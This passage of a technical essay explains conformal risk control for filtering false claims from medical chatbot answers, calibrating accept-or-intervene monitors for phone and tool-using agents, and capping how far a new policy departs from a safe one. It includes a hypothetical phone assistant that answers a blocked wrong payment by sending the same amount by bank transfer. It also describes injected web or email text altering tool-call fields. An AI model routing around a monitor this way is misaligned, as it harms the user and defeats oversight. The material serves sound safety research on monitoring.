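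The second step compares the clinic's threshold with the oracle's. The clinic assumed a loss of 1 where the oracle used the true loss, which is at most 1. So any threshold that passes the clinic's check also passes the oracle's, which makes the clinic's threshold at least as strict. Because the loss is monotone, the new answer's loss at the clinic's threshold is no higher than at the oracle's, and its expected value is therefore also at most α. The proof uses monotonicity only for this comparison of losses.

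Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For the florist's nine deliveries and α = 0.2, the rule allows one miss, which gives the eighth-smallest error, 8 minutes, as before.

### Why a stricter threshold can make an answer worse

The clinic's loss can understate how much of what the patient reads is wrong. If the filter cuts an answer from ten claims to two and one of those two is false, the loss is only 10%, although half of the remaining claims are false. The share of kept claims that are false would better describe the patient's experience. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate.

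This share isn't monotone. Suppose an answer makes four claims. The claims scored 0.95 and 0.5 are false, and those scored 0.8 and 0.7 are true.

| Threshold | Claims kept | False claims kept | False share of claims kept | False claims kept, as a share of the original four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
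| 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Deleting a false claim lowers the share of false claims in an answer, but deleting a true one raises it if any false claims remain. A stricter filter can therefore make an answer worse when the model has high confidence in a false claim. The strictest threshold is always safe because it deletes every claim, and an empty answer counts as having no false claims.

Without monotonicity, the standard rule can fail badly. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) rework an example of this from the 2024 paper in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. At every threshold except the strictest, each answer has a loss of 1 with some probability above the target, independently of its loss at the other thresholds. If that probability is 20%, the target is 10% and 50 answers are checked, a threshold passes when at most four of the 50 losses are 1, which happens by luck about 1.9%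 of the time. With ten such thresholds, the chance that at least one passes is 17%, and the expected loss is 3.4%. With 100 thresholds, the chance rises to about 85% and the expected loss to 17%, well over the target.

This is the optimiser's curse again, and it gets worse with every threshold the clinic tries. More data solve the problem in this example. With 200 checked answers, a bad threshold hardly ever passes, and the expected loss for 100 thresholds is about 0.1%.

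### Searching from the safe end

Prinster and colleagues' method, generalised conformal risk control, reverses the direction of the search. The clinic starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step, checking the same corrected average each time. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed, so every stricter threshold has passed too. The 2024 paper had already described this rule, but showed only that it controls the risk as the amount of data grows without limit.

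For monotone losses, both rules choose the same threshold. For the independent losses with 50 answers, the clinic leaves the safe threshold only if the one next to it passes by luck, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 1.9%, or about 0.4%, however many thresholds there are. However, the search can stop at a small bump in the average loss and miss a safe, more useful threshold beyond it.

Most of the earlier proof still works. An oracle that searches the same way, using all n+1 answers, has an expected loss of at most α at its own threshold and at any stricter one that depends only on the pile. The clinic's threshold is at least as strict as the oracle's, but it also depends on which answer is new, because the clinic calibrates on all the others. Leaving an answer out may lead to the threshold at which that answer has its highest loss.

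*Conformal Policy Control* gives a counterexample with three loss functions, which shows that this can happen in every case. The counterexample sets the maximum loss B to 1.5α, which is 0.3 when α = 0.2. Two of the three cases are calibration data and the third is new.

| Setting | Loss of case 1 | Loss of case 2 | Loss of case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
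| Second | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 3 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3. If case 1 is new, the losses of cases 2 and 3 add up to 0.3 at each of the first three settings, so the search reaches the first and boldest one, where case 1 has a loss of 0.3. If case 2 is new, the boldest setting fails with a sum of 0.45, and the search ends at the second, where case 2 has a loss of 0.3. If case 3 is new, the second setting fails, and the search ends at the third, where case 3 has a loss of 0.3. The new case's loss is 0.3, or 1.5α, whichever case it is, even though no setting has an average loss above 0.2.

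To exclude such cases, the theorem limits how fast the loss can change and how far the threshold can move. Suppose that the loss changes by at most K times the change in the threshold, and that replacing one calibration point moves the chosen threshold by ε on average. Then the expected loss is at most

α + Kε.

If moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the loss by at most 0.02, then K = 2. With ε = 0.005, the expected loss can exceed the target by at most one percentage point. If the clinic knows K, it can use its data to estimate the largest possible shift and aim for a lower target, which restores the guarantee at α.

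The share of false claims in an answer doesn't satisfy this condition on a continuous scale, because it jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score. The clinic could instead choose from a fixed list of thresholds numbered 1 to 200. The loss can then change by at most 1 per step, so K = 1, and ε is the average number of steps the chosen threshold moves when the clinic swaps one checked answer for another. This bound is useful only if such a swap rarely moves the threshold.

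### Measuring stability by the loss

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, measures stability differently. For each answer in the pile, he takes its loss at a threshold calibrated without it and subtracts its loss at the threshold calibrated on the whole pile. The average of these differences, the gap, measures how much risk comes from not having seen the new case. If a rule keeps the expected loss at α minus the gap when it can use all n+1 answers, it keeps the expected loss at α when it has to leave the new one out.

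For a monotone loss and the standard rule, the gap is never positive, so the original guarantee follows. For other losses, the gap's size depends on the shape of the average loss. Suppose individual losses change smoothly, and their average crosses the target steeply and doesn't come close to it again at bolder thresholds. Then removing one answer moves the threshold only slightly, and the excess over α shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For example, if individual losses change by at most 5 per unit of threshold and the average crosses the target with a slope of 0.5, 500 calibration answers give an excess of at most 5/(0.5 × 501), or about two percentage points. If the average touches the target in two separate places, removing one answer may move the threshold from one to the other. For general bounded losses on an evenly spaced grid, Angelopoulos proves only a slower rate of about 1/√n.

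In practice, he estimates the gap with the bootstrap. He draws new data sets at random from the calibration data, with replacement, computes the gap on each, and lowers the target by the average gap. He has no proof for the estimate itself and lists this as a problem for future work.

The correction was small in his experiments. One task was to mark polyps in medical images, with a limit on the share of marked pixels that lay outside a polyp. This loss has the same form as the false share of an answer. With 500 calibration images, the estimated gap was 0.007 percentage points, and the results with and without the correction overlapped almost entirely. In another test, an image classifier could decline to answer when its confidence was low, but had to be right 90% of the time when it answered. With 1,000 calibration images, the estimated gap was 0.6 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy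 was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it.

His theorem also covers rules that set several parameters at once, which neither of the other two papers does. In a third experiment, he adjusted predictions of whether defendants would reoffend so that they were right on average for three racial groups and both sexes, although these groups overlap.

### Counting the thresholds

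Aldirawi and colleagues keep the standard rule and ask how much harm it can do when the clinic chooses from m thresholds. For a single threshold, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n bounded losses lies far from its true mean. Adding up these chances over all m thresholds limits the largest error among them. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is therefore at most α plus

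D = √(log(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n log(2m))).

With 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.6 for 100,000. Doubling the number of thresholds adds less than half a percentage point at any of these sizes. To get a guarantee at α itself, the clinic runs the rule with a target of α − D, provided the strictest threshold meets that lower target.

They also prove that the standard rule can't do much better in general, because for some distributions its excess is of the order of √(log m / n). A different rule might still avoid this excess, as the search from the safe end does in the example with independent losses. If the loss changes smoothly, the bound no longer grows with the number of thresholds, and if the loss is monotone, the excess disappears.

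The three results ask for different things.

| | Rule | Main assumptions | Excess over α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Stop at the first failure from the safe end | Exchangeable data, a setting safe for every case, loss changes at a limited rate K | At most Kε |
| Angelopoulos | Any rule that ignores the order of the data | Exchangeable data, a known limit on the leave-one-out gap | At most the gap, about 1/n for smooth losses with one clear crossing |
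| Aldirawi and colleagues | Standard rule on m thresholds | Independent draws, strictest setting safe on average | At most D, about √(log m / n) |

To use the first two results, the clinic must estimate or assume how the rule behaves on its data. The third needs only m and n, but it has to allow for the worst possible loss function. For 500 cases and 100 thresholds, D is 8 percentage points, over a thousand times the gap that Angelopoulos estimated for the polyp images. Prinster and colleagues conclude that neither their theorem nor his is a special case of the other. Their search is always at least as cautious as his rule for a single parameter, but the stability condition it requires is generally easier to satisfy.

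Aldirawi and colleagues tested their corrected rule on simulated data and on object detection in photographs. The simulation used 10,000 calibration cases, 100 thresholds and a target loss of 15%. In 400 repetitions, the average loss on the test data exceeded the target in about 10.5% of runs with the standard rule, 3% with the bootstrap correction and none with their rule. Their rule also produced the smallest prediction sets.

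For the photographs, the loss combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many, and the target was 33%. With 2,500 calibration images, the standard rule exceeded the target in 48% of 3,000 random splits, the bootstrap-corrected rule in 45% and the paper's rule in about 1%. A rate near half is not a violation, because a rule whose loss exactly meets the target on average will exceed it about half the time. The paper's rule was more cautious and so reported more objects, 8.7 per image compared with 5.1 for the standard rule. Its exact guarantee didn't clearly apply, because even the strictest setting had a measured loss of about 32%, above the corrected target of about 29%.

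The bound also extends to cases where the new data differ from the calibration data, such as when a chatbot moves from a general clinic to a children's hospital. The user multiplies each loss by the likelihood ratio of its case, which must be known and can't exceed a limit W. The main part of the excess then grows in proportion to W, so with W = 5 the clinic needs 25 times as much data for the same precision. The strictest setting must also be safe by some margin. The theorem doesn't cover estimated ratios, which add further error.

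### The test on medical answers

Prinster and colleagues tested generalised conformal risk control on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with reference answers. MedLFQA combines 3,047 health questions from consumers, 1,077 from the K-QA set, 627 about medicines and 100 that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine.

The answers and labels came from Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, who prepared them in 2024. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote an answer to each question. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged whether the reference answer supported each claim. In the main test, a language model produced the confidence scores by rating its own confidence in each claim.

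The experiment used 25 random splits, each with 70% of the questions (about 3,400) for calibration and 30% (about 1,450) for testing. Each method had 200 candidate thresholds, and the target for the false share ranged from 0.5% to 10% in steps of 0.5 percentage points. Prinster and colleagues measured usefulness by recall, the share of an answer's true claims that the filter kept.

Generalised conformal risk control kept the false share, averaged over the splits, at or below the target at every level. Its recall was at least as high as that of the two comparison methods, and often much higher. The same pattern appeared when the confidence scores came from the probabilities the model gave its own words, or from how often a claim recurred.

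The finite-grid bound applies to any rule that picks a threshold whose corrected average passes the check, as long as the list of thresholds is fixed in advance, so it also covers the search from the safe end. With 200 thresholds and 3,400 answers, D is about 3.2 percentage points. The bound therefore guarantees a false share of at most about 13% at a target of 10%, and at most about 4% at a target of 1%. The much closer control in the test is an experimental finding about these data, which the bound does not guarantee.

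### Why the other methods deleted more

One alternative makes the loss monotone before applying the standard rule. At each threshold, it replaces an answer's loss with the answer's highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. In the example with four claims, the false claim with a score of 0.95 produces a loss of 100% at a threshold of 0.9. The monotone version therefore assigns the answer a loss of 100% at every lower threshold, although the actual loss at 0.6 is 33%.

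The search from the safe end also takes the worst case over stricter thresholds, but only after averaging over answers. Suppose one answer has a loss of 1 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0 at 0.8, and another has the reverse. The average is 0.5 at both thresholds, so its worst value is 0.5. If the clinic first takes the worst value for each answer, both count as 1 at a threshold of 0.6, and the average is 1. Losses for individual answers usually peak at different thresholds, so taking the worst case first exaggerates the risk. The clinic then needs a stricter filter, which removes more true claims. In exchange, this monotone version has an exact guarantee at α, with no extra term.

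The other alternative is Learn Then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed to limit the chance that a particular calibration set yields a threshold whose true average loss exceeds α. Wan and colleagues gave the same kind of guarantee for logged decisions. The method tests every threshold and corrects for the number of tests, much as Fannjiang and Park did for design algorithms. It has to leave a margin for unlucky calibration data, while a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets lets lucky and unlucky sets offset each other.

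Lower recall therefore doesn't make Learn Then Test a worse method. A clinic that calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients has good reason to want the stronger guarantee. A company that recalibrates for each of hundreds of clinics may care more about the average across clinics.

### Reading the false-claim rate

The answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the test provides little evidence of how often current models make false medical claims. It evaluates the calibration method, which works the same way for any model. A clinic that switches to a better model should be able to keep more claims at the same target, but it needs newly checked answers to recalibrate because the old confidence scores no longer apply.

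The labels limit the conclusions more seriously. A claim counted as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo found no support for it in the reference answer. A correct claim could count as false because the reference left it out, and a false claim would count as true if the model missed the error. Language models also wrote many of the reference answers. In K-QA, for example, physicians wrote them for only 201 of the 1,077 questions. The guarantee applies to the labels as they are, so a clinic that wants to limit medically false claims needs doctors to check its calibration answers.

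Empty answers also lower the false share, just as infinite prediction sets raise coverage. If the filter deletes everything in 40% of answers, the false share can average 16.7% in the other 60% and the overall average will still meet a 10% target. Measuring recall exposes this problem, since an empty answer keeps none of its true claims.

The average can also hide poor results for a small group of questions, as it did for the florist's back-street deliveries. Consumer health questions make up 63% of the collection, and those sent to the National Library of Medicine only 2%. Cherian and colleagues had developed a method whose guarantees hold across groups of questions, but it was for the simpler loss, which records whether any false claim remains.

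### What a filter can't change

The clinic applies its threshold after the model has written its answer, so the threshold doesn't change which questions patients ask or how the model responds. The edited answers can therefore stay exchangeable with the checked ones. If the clinic retrained the model to earn better ratings from patients, the old threshold would lose its guarantee. The weighted version by Aldirawi and colleagues could correct for this only if the clinic had finalized the new model without using the calibration answers.

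Filtering also requires an output with parts that can be removed. Raising τ deletes false claims from an existing answer and so changes its loss. But no threshold changes whether a laboratory can produce a protein that the agent has already proposed. The agent can only propose infeasible proteins less often, so conformal policy control attaches the parameter to the policy instead of the loss.

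## Tool-using software agents: deciding when to act and when to stop

Once a software agent has tapped "Pay now" or sent an email, its developers can't filter the result the way a clinic filters a chatbot's answer. They can instead add an accept-or-intervene rule, which lets a step or a whole run proceed if it looks safe enough. Otherwise, the rule stops it, refers it to a person, or makes the agent try again.

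A phone agent can tap anywhere on the screen and type any text, so nobody could collect calibration data for every possible action. Accept-or-intervene rules instead give each proposed action a single risk score between 0 and 1 and calibrate only the threshold. The loss is 1 if the agent goes ahead and does harm, and 0 otherwise. For a given set of cases, a stricter threshold can only block more actions, so the loss is monotone and standard conformal risk control applies. With a 5% limit on expected loss, 19 labelled cases can be enough to set a threshold, however many actions the agent could take. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the rule then blocks too many actions.

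### Checking every tap on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents such a rule for agents that operate phone apps. A model called the Guardian scores each proposed tap, swipe or text entry based on the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. The action goes ahead if its score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider.

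They calibrate the threshold on labelled steps from runs of fixed base agents. The bounded loss is the share of all proposed steps that are both harmful and executed. The total includes blocked steps, just as the total in the clinic's loss included deleted claims, so the harmful share of executed steps alone can be higher. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's remark that a limit of 1% keeps harm to 1% of autonomous actions.

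With a 5% limit on the harm rate, the calibrated threshold let 89.95% of 1,075 held-out steps proceed, and 2.42% of all steps were harmful and executed. When the Diagnostician handled the rejected steps, 93.30% proceeded and the harm rate rose to 5.67%, above the limit. The theorem covers the threshold but not steps that proceed after a review.

The main comparison used 150 harmful tasks from Phone-Harm, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues wrote for this purpose. CORA's base agent was AutoGLM, an open model for operating phones.

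| Agent | Steps harmful and executed | Steps executed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84% | 43.33% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.55% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.44% |
| AutoGLM with a safety prompt | 4.30% | 45.45% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37% | 47.47% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% |

AutoGLM did slightly more harm with CORA than without it, but executed far more steps. The paper calls the last column "Goal Achievement Rate", but its appendix defines it as the share of steps executed, which does not measure whether the agent finished the task. The reported harm rate per executed step was lower with CORA (5.34%) than without it (6.42%). However, for three of the other agents, the paper reports less harm per executed step than per proposed step, which is impossible under its own definitions, so I would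 not put much weight on this comparison. On 20 harmless tasks from another benchmark, AutoGLM completed six alone and eight with CORA, but 20 tasks are too few to show a difference.

The 4.37% is an observed rate, not a guaranteed one, because people wrote the Phone-Harm tasks separately from the calibration data and the two may not be exchangeable. The automated judge that labelled the test steps also had instructions to allow doubtful actions for two of the three kinds of harm, which may have lowered the count.

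Steps from the same run also resemble one another. Feng and colleagues keep each run within one part of the data split, which prevents leakage but doesn't make the steps exchangeable. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a method for handing single steps from a small model to a larger one. The paper makes no conformal claim because the method doesn't verify that steps are exchangeable.

### What the agent does after a block

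Suppose the florist has a phone assistant that pays her suppliers, and she has logged 100 runs of ten steps each without checks. In 20 runs, the last step pays the wrong amount. The Guardian scores those 20 steps at 0.9 and all others below 0.5. With a limit of 1%, the rule allows at most nine harmful steps in the log, so it sets the threshold just below 0.9 and blocks all 20.

Once the rule is in force, the assistant responds to each block by sending the same wrong amount by bank transfer. This step never occurred in the log, and the Guardian scores it at 0.4. The 100 runs now contain 1,020 proposed steps, including 20 harmful ones that go ahead. That is about 2%, twice the limit. The assistant's policy and the florist's suppliers are the same as before, but the rule led the assistant into situations that the calibration data didn't contain.

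CORA has a weighted version that corrects for apps being used more or less often than in the calibration data. The weights could correct for more frequent use of the banking app, but not for a new way of using it. Feng and colleagues do not claim that the weights restore the exact guarantee. *TwinCheck* (2026), which replaces doubtful tool calls, also calibrates on runs without replacements and notes that behaviour may diverge after a replacement.

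Ending the run at the first block avoids this problem, because everything up to that point happens as it would have without the rule. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this approach in a monitor that decides when to stop a coding agent. They label each run by whether it would have needed intervention if left to run. To bound false alarms and missed failures, they assume that past and future runs are exchangeable within each class and that the learned monitor is stable. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs to fix, the monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens but stopped 13.64% of the runs that it should have left alone.

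### One score for the whole run

Calibrating on whole runs also removes the need for exchangeable steps. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply this to agents that retrieve documents, call tools and then answer. They combine the risk scores of a run's T steps into

S = 1 − (1 − S_1)(1 − S_2) ... (1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.316. One very doubtful step is enough to make the combined score high, and so are many slightly doubtful ones. For example, ten steps with scores of 0.05 give 0.40.

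An audit labels each past run as failed if any of its steps failed. The rule limits the share of all runs that both fail and are accepted. With 99 calibration runs and a limit of 8%, it picks the highest threshold that accepts at most seven failed runs. The theorem requires the past runs and the next one to be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

If intervening means withholding the answer, the threshold doesn't change how runs unfold, and the guarantee holds. If the agent instead retrieves again or calls another tool, the guarantee doesn't cover what goes wrong afterwards, because the loss counts every intervention as 0. Withholding an answer also can't undo a payment a tool has already made. For such cases the method includes an alarm that can stop a run midway. Its theorem limits false alarms while the risk is acceptable, but doesn't limit missed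 failures. The alarm is also calculated from actual losses, which may not be known until a later audit.

To handle conditions that change over time, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that resemble current ones. Their second theorem bounds the risk, with a chosen probability, by α + L × W, where W is the distance between the weighted past runs and the current ones, and L limits how fast the risk can change with that distance. Users have to estimate both L and W. In the paper's own check, the estimated margin, including sampling error, had a median of 67.5 percentage points, on top of a target of 8%. The measured risk was 0.3%, but the method intervened in 97.7% of runs.

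None of the experiments used a language model. In a simulation with 20 random seeds, tools and retrieval became less reliable partway through. After that change, the average risk was 11.0% with a score for the final answer alone, 2.4% with a fixed threshold on the whole-run score, and 1.9% with the full method. In the most realistic test, a program fetched passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set, and sometimes called a counting tool. After the tasks became harder, the risk was 35.5% with the final-answer score, 14.5% with a retrieval score, 22.9% with the fixed whole-run threshold, and 5.5% with the full method. Scoring the whole run was not enough to meet the target in this test.

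The full method met the requirement by intervening in 86.4% of the tasks, compared with 56.4% for the final-answer score. If the reported risk is the loss defined above, about 40% of the accepted runs failed (5.5% of all tasks, out of the 13.6% accepted). That is still much lower than the 91.4% failure rate of retrieval alone across all tasks.

### Choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one

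In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) train the policy and the threshold together. In each round, a small language model answers a question, and GPT-4o judges the answer and offers its own. The policy then assigns probabilities to three actions: return the small model's answer, return GPT-4o's, or go on to another round, up to four in total.

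The system takes every action whose probability is at least a threshold κ. Suppose two answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and trying another round has probability 0.2. The system returns both answers at κ = 0.25, and at κ = 0.15 it also tries another round. The user gets a set of up to eight answers. The method bounds the loss, which is the share of questions where this set misses the right answer even though one of the rounds would have produced it. If 15% of questions are not answered correctly in any round, 90% coverage can mean a right answer for only 75% of questions.

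During training, Si and colleagues adjust κ with an online conformal update, although the printed formula has the wrong sign and would shrink the sets after a miss. They then freeze the policy and calibrate κ on the system's own results for 200 held-out questions. The table gives their results on 200 test questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and 200 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used LLaMA-2-7B as the small model and set the target coverage at 90%.

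| Method | HotpotQA cost | HotpotQA coverage | MMLU cost | MMLU coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and threshold trained together | 6.6 cents | 90.2% | 7.9 cents | 92.0% |
| Policy trained first, then calibrated | 7.8 cents | 90.5% | 22.3 cents | 90.2% |
| Fixed thresholds on GPT-4o's uncertainty | 9.2 cents | 92.3% | 17.0 cents | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o alone, deciding when to stop | 827.0 cents | 90.8% | 104.6 cents | 96.0% |
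| Trained policy, one answer only | 4.7 cents | 83.2% | 9.2 cents | 70.0% |

The joint method returned an average of 2.35 answers on HotpotQA and 2.14 on MMLU, so the user still had to choose among them. Its advantage disappeared when the coverage target was 80%. At that target, it reached 80.1% coverage on MMLU at a cost of 7.6 cents, while fixed thresholds reached 88.9% for the same cost.

Here the guarantee still holds when the threshold κ changes. Only one of the three actions continues the process, so Si and colleagues can run all four rounds for each calibration question and work out which answers the method would have returned at any κ. Lowering κ can only add answers. A complete record like this isn't available for an agent on a phone, because each tap can open a different screen.

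### What a single score can hide

A tool call has several fields, and errors in some are much worse than in others. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which text on a web page or in an email changes what an agent enters. Fields that name a recipient or an account make up about 12% of all fields in the paper's data, so a 1% limit on the average violation rate over all fields allows violations in up to about 8% of recipient and account fields. In one test with a 10% limit, a single threshold kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked recipient or account field.

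One method calibrates a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% limit, it kept violations in recipient and account fields between 0% and 0.3% across six language models, but utility scores were only 9.4% to 14.9%. Separate thresholds can also leave too little calibration data for some kinds of field, a problem that a single score avoids. A 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration fields of each kind, and there were at most 22 for passwords and other credentials, so these had to share a threshold with other high-risk fields.

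A risk score also doesn't show whether intervening would help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) considers situations that have the same probability of failure but differ in whether a check can prevent the failure. In a simulation built to include both kinds, the best rule based only on failure probability chose a different action from the ideal rule in 18.1% of cases.

### After the agent is retrained

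*CORA* and *ToolChain-CRC* neither prove nor test that a threshold stays valid for a retrained agent. Training that rewards finished tasks favours actions that the threshold allows, including harmful ones whose risk the score underestimates. A score of 0.4 may then correspond to more harm than it did in the calibration data. In Si and colleagues' method, the online update controls the long-run average while the policy changes, but the final calibration applies only to the frozen policy.

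*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends recalibrating on fresh data from the updated agent. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) instead monitors the risk while reinforcement learning continues, with a test that uses only information available before each new outcome.

Monitoring is harder if nobody learns what a blocked action would have done. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that if losses are observed only for released outputs and the data can change arbitrarily, no method that releases anything can guarantee to keep the risk within the limit at all times. In its tests on structured text, fixed thresholds and adaptive conformal inference exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers to new data, while a monitor that also received the outcomes of withheld outputs never exceeded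 it.

Developers can get such labels in a sandbox, where a wrong payment costs nothing. If no realistic sandbox exists, they have to let the new agent act before they have a valid threshold for it.

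## Conformal policy control: how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

Developers who can't test a new agent in a sandbox may have records of what an older, safer agent did. Conformal policy control uses these records to determine how far the new agent may depart from the old one, before the new agent takes any action. Prinster and colleagues designed it for losses that no setting can alter, such as whether cells can produce a protein the agent proposed.

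The control parameter therefore acts on the policy. Suppose a protein laboratory has a safe policy π0, whose proposals fail at an acceptable rate, and an optimised policy πt, trained to propose proteins that bind more tightly. The laboratory doesn't know how often πt's proposals will fail. It could find out by ordering a large batch of them, but that would mean taking the risk it wants to limit.

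### Capping the likelihood ratio

Conformal policy control limits how much more likely than under π0 an action can become. Wherever πt gives an action a in context x more than β times its probability under π0, the method lowers it to that level. It then divides all the results by their sum ψ, the normalising constant, to turn them back into probabilities:

π_β(a | x) = min(πt(a | x), β π0(a | x)) / ψ.

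Suppose the laboratory chooses among four proteins, A to D, and cells can produce all of them except D. The safe policy π0 chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The optimised policy πt chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, because its model predicts that D binds best. The loss is 1 for D and 0 for the others, so the risk is 10% under π0 and 60% under πt. The laboratory accepts a risk of up to 30%, so α = 0.3.

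The likelihood ratios πt/π0 are 0.25, 0.33, 1 and 6. Different caps give the following policies.

| Cap β | ψ | A | B | C | D (the risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 1.71 | 0.57 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 35% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 14% | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

At β = 0.25, every ratio is at or above the cap, so every probability becomes a quarter of its value under π0, and dividing by ψ restores π0 exactly. At β = 6, the cap no longer lowers any probability, so the policy is πt. Between 1 and 6, the cap affects only D, and the risk is 0.1β/(0.4 + 0.1β). If the laboratory knew these risks, it would choose β = 1.71, where the risk reaches 30%.

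An action can still become more than β times as likely as under π0, because the division by ψ comes after the cap. At β = 1.71, the probability of D rises from 10% to 30%, a factor of β/ψ = 3.

Many older methods also keep a new policy close to a trusted one, for instance by penalising the distance between them. The strength of the penalty doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate, so users usually have to try several values. Damani and colleagues used a likelihood ratio as a safety filter in 2023, but users still had to tune its threshold. In conformal policy control, the user states the acceptable risk α, and the calibration data determine β.

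### Calibrating the cap

The laboratory doesn't know the risk at each cap, but it has calibration data, which are past orders with recorded outcomes that it didn't use to train πt. It also draws some proposals from πt on a computer, which is safe because nobody makes these proteins. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Compute the likelihood ratio πt/π0 of every calibration action and every proposal.
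2. Use these ratios to build a grid of candidate values for β, and start with the smallest.
3. Estimate ψ for this β by averaging min(β/ρ, 1) over the proposals, where ρ is a proposal's likelihood ratio.
4. Give each calibration action i a weight w_i, its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. In the first round that policy is π0. In later rounds it is a mixture of all past policies.
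5. Make an allowance for the next action, which the agent hasn't drawn yet. Assume that it will have the largest possible loss, B, and give it the largest weight found among the proposals, w_max.
6. Check whether the weighted average loss is within the limit:

(w_1 L_1 + ... + w_n L_n + w_max B) / (w_1 + ... + w_n + w_max) ≤ α.

7. If it is, move to the next β on the grid and repeat from step 3. At the first failure, stop and use the last β that passed.

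If all the weights are equal, the check in step 6 is the same one the clinic used for its filter. The search starts from the safe end, as in generalised conformal risk control. If even the smallest β fails, the laboratory keeps π0.

Suppose the laboratory has 100 past orders in exactly π0's proportions, so 40 are for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. The factor 1/ψ is common to all the weights and cancels. For β between 1 and 6, that leaves a weight of 0.25 for each A, 1/3 for each B, 1 for each C and β for each D. The weights of the 100 orders add up to 10 + 10 + 20 + 10β. The next order might be for D, so it also gets a weight of β and a loss of 1. The check becomes

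11β / (40 + 11β) ≤ 0.3,

and the search stops near β = 1.56. The laboratory will then order D 28% of the time. The remaining two percentage points are the cost of the allowance for the next order, and this cost shrinks as the laboratory collects more data.

| Past orders, in π0's proportions | Highest cap that passes | True risk at that cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 17.6% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 22.2% |
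| 100 | 1.56 | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.70 | 29.8% |

These caps require a fine grid. If the grid contained only the four observed ratios, the search would stop at β = 1 with a risk of 20%, because the next value, 6, fails. A fine grid matters less for long sequences, where almost every draw has a different ratio.

The laboratory can change α without retraining either policy. With the same 100 orders and α = 0.4, the cap rises to 2.42 and the true risk to 38%. With α = 0.1, the search fails at the first step. All weights are equal at the smallest cap, and the check gives 11/101, or 10.9%, which is above the 10% limit. π0 does meet this limit, but the check can't confirm it from these data, so the laboratory keeps using π0.

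### Records without a single failure

The allowance for the next action matters most when the calibration data contain no failures. Suppose π0 orders D once in 1,000 orders, while πt still orders it 60% of the time. A set of 100 past orders would contain no D about 90% of the time. Without the allowance, the weighted loss for such a set would be zero at every cap, and the laboratory would deploy πt with its risk of 60%.

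With the allowance, the past orders have a total weight of about 40, so the check is β/(40 + β) ≤ 0.3. The search stops near β = 17. Before renormalising, D is then 17 times as likely as under π0, but the true risk is only about 4%. The laboratory reaches this result without evidence about D, because it assumes the worst about the action whose probability has grown most.

The cap also limits good actions, because it depends only on how much more often πt chooses an action than π0 does. If πt had found an excellent protein that π0 almost never orders, the cap would restrict it as much as it restricts D.

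### Why the search stops at the first failure

A higher cap usually means more risk, but there are exceptions. Suppose a laboratory chooses among three proteins, and cells can't produce the second. The laboratory orders them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 under the safe policy, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 under the optimised policy. As β rises to 2, the probabilities of the second and third proteins increase equally while that of the first decreases, and the risk climbs from 10% to 40%. Above β = 2, only the third protein's probability increases, and the risk falls to 20% at β = 7, where the policy is πt.

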